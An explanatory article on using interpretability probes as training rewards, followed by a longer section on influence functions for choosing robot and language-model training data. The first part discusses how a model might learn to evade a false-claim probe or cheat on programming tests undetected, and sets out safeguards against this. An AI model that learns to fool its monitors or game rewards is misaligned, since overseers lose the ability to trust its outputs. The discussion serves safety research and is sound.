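Suppose a model makes 100 false claims a day and a probe flags 90 of them. After training, the probe flags 18. If it still catches 90% of false claims, the model now makes only 20 a day. If the model has learned to evade the probe, it may still make 100, with 82 undetected. The probe's count is the same in both cases, so someone has to check the claims by other means.

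Checking for false claims without a probe is expensive but possible. There may be no other way to detect deception or hidden motives, so many safety researchers want to keep interpretability tools out of training and use them only for testing. Yeung and Ramaswamy's results support this concern, since rewarding their model with a probe that detected correctness almost perfectly made the model much less accurate.

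Goodfire's main safeguard is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model as it reads the text that the model in training has written. The model in training can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations, because the probes don't read them. It can still learn wording that misleads the copy, such as a confident but wrong correction.

A second safeguard limits how far training may move the model. Prasad and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward:

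final reward = reward − 0.02 × D

D measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. Odd phrasing that exploits the probe would usually increase D. But the researchers replaced the reference copy with the current model every 192 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the model changes more than how far it moves from the original overall.

These safeguards appear to have worked in this case. Gemini's fact-checks, which don't use the probes, confirmed that false claims had fallen. The reward probes also remained useful on the trained model's own activations. When the researchers used them to choose among 32 replies, the chosen reply resolved 55% of the flagged errors, the same as when they ran the probes on the frozen copy.

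The probes that flag false claims provide another check on the training, because their scores were not part of the reward. They caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards. If the model had learned a general way to disguise false claims, this figure should have fallen.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes making this separation a rule, with different tools for training and testing. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly. The testing tools, such as activation oracles, can be slow and thorough because a developer needs them only before release.

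How much protection this gives depends on how different the tools are. Two probes trained on the same labels probably share many blind spots, so wording that misleads one may mislead the other. Goodfire acknowledges that its tools may share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent the test can be. Repeatedly retraining the reward probe to catch new evasions could reduce the protection further, because it would reward the model for becoming hard for any probe of that kind to read.

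False claims are also a relatively easy case. Gemma can satisfy the probes honestly by admitting that it isn't sure, and nothing else in this training rewarded it for making things up. A model that earns rewards by cheating on programming tests might lose them if it worked honestly, but would keep them if it cheated in ways the probe can't detect, so training would push it much harder towards evasion. Goodfire's result doesn't show that a frozen copy would withstand that pressure.

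Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might eventually teach even their model to evade the probes. Goodfire likewise acknowledges, in an interview with two of its founders (The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*), that its methods for guiding training are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet. A developer who uses these methods anyway should keep at least one detector out of training and regularly have people or a separate model fact-check a fresh sample of answers. At Gemini's price of $35 per thousand searches, checking 1,000 claims after every tenth step would add about $1,300 to a 360-step run.

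## Choosing robot training data with influence functions

Goodfire's probes scored what a model wrote during training. A developer can also improve a model by choosing better training examples. Persona vectors can help choose examples only for traits the developer has named, but influence functions can estimate an example's effect on any result the developer can measure, such as how often a robot succeeds.

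Influence functions come from statistics. Koh and Liang brought the technique to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) and used it, among other things, to find mislabelled training examples.

### What happens when one example goes

The exact way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it. With 300 examples, that takes 300 retrainings. An influence function estimates all 300 effects from a single trained model:

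change in f when z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), n is the number of training examples, ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on example z, and f is the result of interest.

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how steeply the loss on z rises as each parameter changes, and so how strongly z pulls on the parameters. In a fully trained model, the pulls of all the examples cancel out, so removing z makes the parameters move. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves. The same pull moves the parameters further where the loss is flatter, because the other examples hold them in place less firmly. Multiplying ∇ℓ by the inverse Hessian converts the missing pull into a change in the parameters, and multiplying by ∇f converts that into a change in the result.

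Suppose the training data are 1, 2 and 9, and the model has one parameter, its guess for every value. If the loss is half the squared error, the best guess is the mean, 4. The test value is 2, so the test loss is ½(4 − 2)² = 2. To estimate the effect of removing the 9, we divide the gradient of its loss, 4 − 9 = −5, by the Hessian, 1, and by the number of training values, 3. The estimated change is −5/3, which moves the guess from 4 to about 2.33. Retraining without the 9 would move it to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

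The formula underestimates the change because it measures the curvature with the 9 still in the data. It therefore divides the 9's pull by 3, although only two examples remain. Dividing by 2 gives −2.5, the true change. With 3,000 examples, the difference between dividing by 3,000 and by 2,999 is negligible. But suppose the data consist of a thousand 1s, a thousand 2s and a thousand 9s, and the developer removes all the 9s. Adding up the thousand separate estimates gives 2.33 again, while the true answer is still 1.5. The formula is accurate for removing one example from many, but developers who curate data often remove a third or more.

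The formula also treats the test loss as a straight line. At a guess of 4, the loss has a slope of 2, so the estimated change is 2 × −1.67 = −3.33. That would make the test loss negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

| Removed value | Estimated new mean | True new mean | Estimated change in test loss | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.50 | +2.00 | +4.13 |
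| 2 | 4.67 | 5.00 | +1.33 | +2.50 |
| 9 | 2.33 | 1.50 | −3.33 | −1.88 |

The scores have the wrong sizes but the right order, which is all a developer needs to pick out the worst examples. The table also shows that influence differs from similarity. The 1 is more valuable than the 2, even though the test value is 2, because it does more to offset the 9. Scores calculated on the full dataset can't show that the 1 becomes harmful once the 9 is gone. Removing the 1 would then move the mean from 1.5 to exactly 2.

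### Replacing loss with success

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to choose training data for robots. In imitation learning, people steer a robot through a task many times, and a model called a policy learns to choose the same actions they did. The loss measures how closely the policy copies each action. It is a poor guide to whether the robot will succeed at the task, because a small early error can put the robot in a position that nobody demonstrated. There is also no correct action to compare with when the robot acts on its own.

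The researchers therefore replaced f with the policy's expected return, counting a success as +1 and a failure as −1. Its gradient is hard to get, since success depends on how real objects slide, bend and fall. They used a standard method from reinforcement learning, which needs only trial runs and their outcomes:

score of a demonstration = average over trial runs of (R × the demonstration's influence on the actions in that run)

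R is +1 or −1. The influence is how much more likely the policy would become to take the actions in the run if the demonstration had more weight in training. It is the sum of the effects of every step of the demonstration on every step of the run, adjusted for length.

Suppose a robot succeeds in two runs and fails in three. A demonstration with an influence of 4 on each success and 1 on each failure scores (4 + 4 − 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = 1. Another, with an influence of 1 on each success and 4 on each failure, scores (1 + 1 − 4 − 4 − 4)/5 = −2, so it is a candidate for removal.

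The calculation takes several shortcuts. The policies were diffusion models, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, and the probability of such an action is hard to compute. Using the training loss, the obvious substitute, picked out demonstrations that rarely resembled what the robot had done, so Agia and colleagues switched to a quantity that earlier work had found to predict the effects of retraining better. They also compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With so many approximations, the scores aren't guaranteed to be right, so the evidence for them has to come from retrained robots.

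### Three simulated tasks and three real ones

The simulated tasks came from RoboMimic, a benchmark with 300 demonstrations per task, given by people of varying skill. The real tasks used a Franka FR3 arm and 120 to 160 demonstrations each. The researchers allowed 100 trial runs for scoring in simulation and 25 on the real robot.

| Task | Problem with the data | Result of choosing by influence on success |
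|---|---|---|
| Lift (simulated) | Mixed skill | No room for improvement, but about 15% of the data was enough |
| Square (simulated) | Mixed skill | Removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse |
| Transport (simulated, two arms) | Mixed skill | Clear improvement |
| Figure-8 (tying a rope) | Mixed skill | Success rate up 38% on average |
| TuckBox (moving a bin under a shelf) | Most demonstrations use a strategy that later fails | From 0% to 84–88% |
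| Bookshelf (pulling out a book) | Background colour coincides with one way of pulling | From 44% to 84% |

In TuckBox, the most impressive case, two-thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding the bin and one-third showed picking it up first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. Since every run scored −1, the demonstrations that had most encouraged sliding ranked lowest. Removing them gave a policy that picked the bin up more often.

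Scoring demonstrations by quality failed here. DemInf, which favours varied but predictable demonstrations, gave the more complicated pick-up a lower score and kept too much sliding data. The comparison slightly favours influence functions, because DemInf uses no trial runs and so could not detect that the bin had changed. Another method, Demo-SCORE, is trained to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, so it couldn't work without a successful run.

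On the simulated tasks, the demonstrations DemInf selected had the best human ratings for skill, but policies trained on them did no better than policies trained on demonstrations selected with influence functions, and often did worse. Demonstrations that look skilful are evidently not always the best for training a policy.

Orgad and colleagues cite this work as an example of actionable interpretability and repeat its best-known result, leading performance with only 33% of the data. That result applies only to the Transport task. It also comes from a version of the method that gives equal weight to influence on success and a separate quality score, which penalises demonstrations with erratic influence. This version produced the best policies on the mixed-skill tasks but did poorly on TuckBox and Bookshelf. A team would need to know what was wrong with its data to decide whether to include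 the quality score.

The real-robot results come from 25 test runs per policy. The 40-point gain on Bookshelf has a margin of error of about 24 points either way, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain.

### A retest against the shortest demonstrations

In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built their own version of the method and compared it with simpler ways of choosing data for Square. One was to keep the shortest demonstrations, which mostly came from the more skilled operators. The table gives success rates. For comparison, a policy trained on all the data succeeded 79.7% of the time.

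| Share of data kept | Influence | Shortest demonstrations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.8% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 70.7% |
| 75% | 82.0% | 80.4% | 76.3% |

Selecting data by influence worked about as well as selecting it simply by length. Influence's advantage over random selection was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while length's advantage at 50% was. This is partly because the researchers trained six policies for length at that level and only three for influence. No selection method significantly beat using all the data, though the true difference for influence at 75% could be anywhere from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.1.

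Agia and colleagues had already found that filtering didn't help on Square, so the retest doesn't contradict their results on Transport or the real robot. But it does make length an obvious baseline for the next study. At 25%, another simple score, which selected for variety, reduced success to 41.7%, far below random selection. In *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026), a different variety score generally beat random selection but trailed most methods that used trial runs or judged quality.

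The influence scores were also unstable in the retest. The researchers scored the demonstrations three times, with separately trained policies and new trial runs, and the correlations between the rankings were only 0.16 to 0.31. When they used each ranking to select 75 of the 300 demonstrations, any two selections shared about 28, compared with 19 expected by chance. Averaging the three rankings should help, but the scoring took 36 GPU-hours, while ranking demonstrations by length takes seconds.

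### Billions of parameters

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert.

Large networks also make the inverse unreliable. If the loss has a curvature of 0.001 in some direction, the inverse multiplies any pull in that direction by 1,000, including the error in measuring it. Researchers usually add a small constant to the curvature, which is called damping. With a constant of 0.1, the multiplier falls to about 10. This makes the scores steadier, but they then depend on the choice of constant. Networks trained from different random starting points also reach different solutions, so an example that matters in one may matter less in another.

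*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation needed for influence functions on π₀, a robot model with billions of parameters, from 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. It does this partly by compressing the gradients. In a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the gradient has 16 million numbers, but at each position in the input it is the product of two lists of 4,000. The computer can shrink each list to, say, 64 numbers before multiplying them, which leaves 4,096. The method also keeps only the main directions in which the compressed gradients vary, so the matrix it has to invert is much smaller.

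On six real tasks, π₀ succeeded in 68% of trials when trained on the two-thirds of demonstrations chosen with influence functions. It succeeded in 60% when trained on all the demonstrations and 50% when trained on a random two-thirds. Each version was tested in 150 trials, so the first version's lead over the one trained on a random selection is convincing, but its lead over the one trained on all the data could be chance.

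Another option is to drop the Hessian. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the gradient of each demonstrated step lines up with gradients from a few good demonstrations. Averaging over all the good steps gave noisy scores, since a step for picking up an object reveals little about turning a screw. The paper therefore scores each step by its best match, then averages these scores over each demonstration. This beat choosing demonstrations by similarity of appearance or movement, by up to 30% on real robots. In the main simulated test, though, half of the demonstrations were outright failures, which are easier to filter out than clumsy successes.

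### Language models and cheap similarity search

The best-known version for language models, *LESS* (Xia et al., 2024), also leaves out the Hessian. It chooses fine-tuning examples for a particular task by comparing the gradients of candidate examples with those of a few examples from the task, at several stages of training. Xia and colleagues reported gains of 2 to 5 points over random selection, while searches for similar words or activations barely beat random selection.

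A better-tuned similarity search reversed that result. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, averaged a model's last-layer activations over each text, with more weight on later words, and picked the candidates closest to the task examples. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven benchmarks and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. The average scores were:

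| Method | Chosen from 200,000 examples | Chosen from 5.8 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Similar activations | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too expensive to run |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |

LESS computes gradients three times for every candidate, while the similarity search runs the model only once per candidate. By the researchers' own estimation rules, scoring with LESS takes about nine times as much computation. The similarity search's advantage grows with the amount of data, because it can search pools that are too large for LESS.

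In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found more favourable results for gradients. They used the same rule to pick examples from each set of scores, so that only the scores differed. LESS led on three of five tasks, but its lead shrank as they selected more examples. With a different pool of data, similarity-based selection matched or beat it.

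Their most useful finding is that LESS predicts loss well but often doesn't choose the data that most improves task scores, which is what developers want. They sorted the candidates into ten groups by closeness to the task and trained a model on 500 examples from each. With LESS, closer groups reliably gave a lower loss on the task examples, while the similarity methods predicted loss poorly. But when they used only the closest groups, a similarity method gave better task scores than LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a higher loss. Agia and colleagues avoided this mismatch between loss and task performance in robotics by scoring success directly.

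A classifier may be enough for removing toxic examples. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Influence methods got much worse at finding them when the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples. In some uses, language models that classified the text did as well or better. No influence method was consistently best across the uses they tested.

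Filtering for pretraining has to use even less compute. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that a classifier based on a language model would need about 6,000 GPU-hours to filter 15 trillion tokens, while a simple word-based classifier could do it in under 1,000 hours on one server without GPUs. In *Luxical* (2025), three filters that needed very different amounts of compute led to similar accuracy, and all did much better than no filtering. Careful selection may also matter less at this stage, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text.

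Influence functions look more promising for smaller, later stages of training. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) describes using them to remove noisy examples and build better reward models. Fine-tuning methods that change few parameters make the Hessian easier to handle. In *Data Efficient RLVR* (2026), repeatedly choosing the most influential 10% of problems reduced the number of reinforcement learning steps a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed by a factor of 2.66. This figure doesn't include the time spent choosing the problems.

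### Retraining as a test

Data selection is easy to check because a developer can train one model on the selected data and another on a different selection, then see with which one the robot drops fewer books. Explanations of refused loans and audits of models are harder to check because someone has to decide what a reason means or what a model believes.

If a robot trained on the selected data performs better than one trained on a random subset of the same size, the scores contain useful information, and if it also performs better than one trained on the full dataset, some of the data did harm. If the aim is only to use less data, the developer should decide beforehand how much loss of performance is acceptable, because a few runs may miss a small loss.

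How researchers measure success can also change the result. In *CuraEval*, keeping the shortest 75% of demonstrations at first appeared to raise success on Square from 76.7% to 86.7%. Those figures came from testing several saved versions of each policy on 50 runs and reporting the best. When the researchers tested the final versions on 200 runs, the same selection scored 79.5% and the full data 80.5%. Picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate success, but the researchers changed several things at once and can't say how much each contributed. Agia and colleagues avoided this problem in simulation by averaging success rates over the last ten versions.

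Retraining is practical for a small robot policy but not for a large language model, so Jiao and colleagues take a partly trained model and train it for only 200 more steps on the selected data. A selection that helps in those 200 steps could still be worse over a full training run.

A good retraining result supports the selection as a whole, not each score in it. Testing individual scores would require retraining on many different subsets, and Jiao and colleagues note that even approximate versions of this test take hundreds of retrainings. One demonstration in 300 probably changes a robot's success rate by less than the random variation between training runs. A team can therefore justify training on the selected data, but it shouldn't tell an operator that her demonstration made the robot fail just because it received a low score. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*,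 Agia (2026) presents the method as a way to diagnose policies as well as to curate data. For diagnosis, someone still has to watch the low-scoring demonstrations, work out what they have in common, such as sliding the bin, and test that explanation on the robot.
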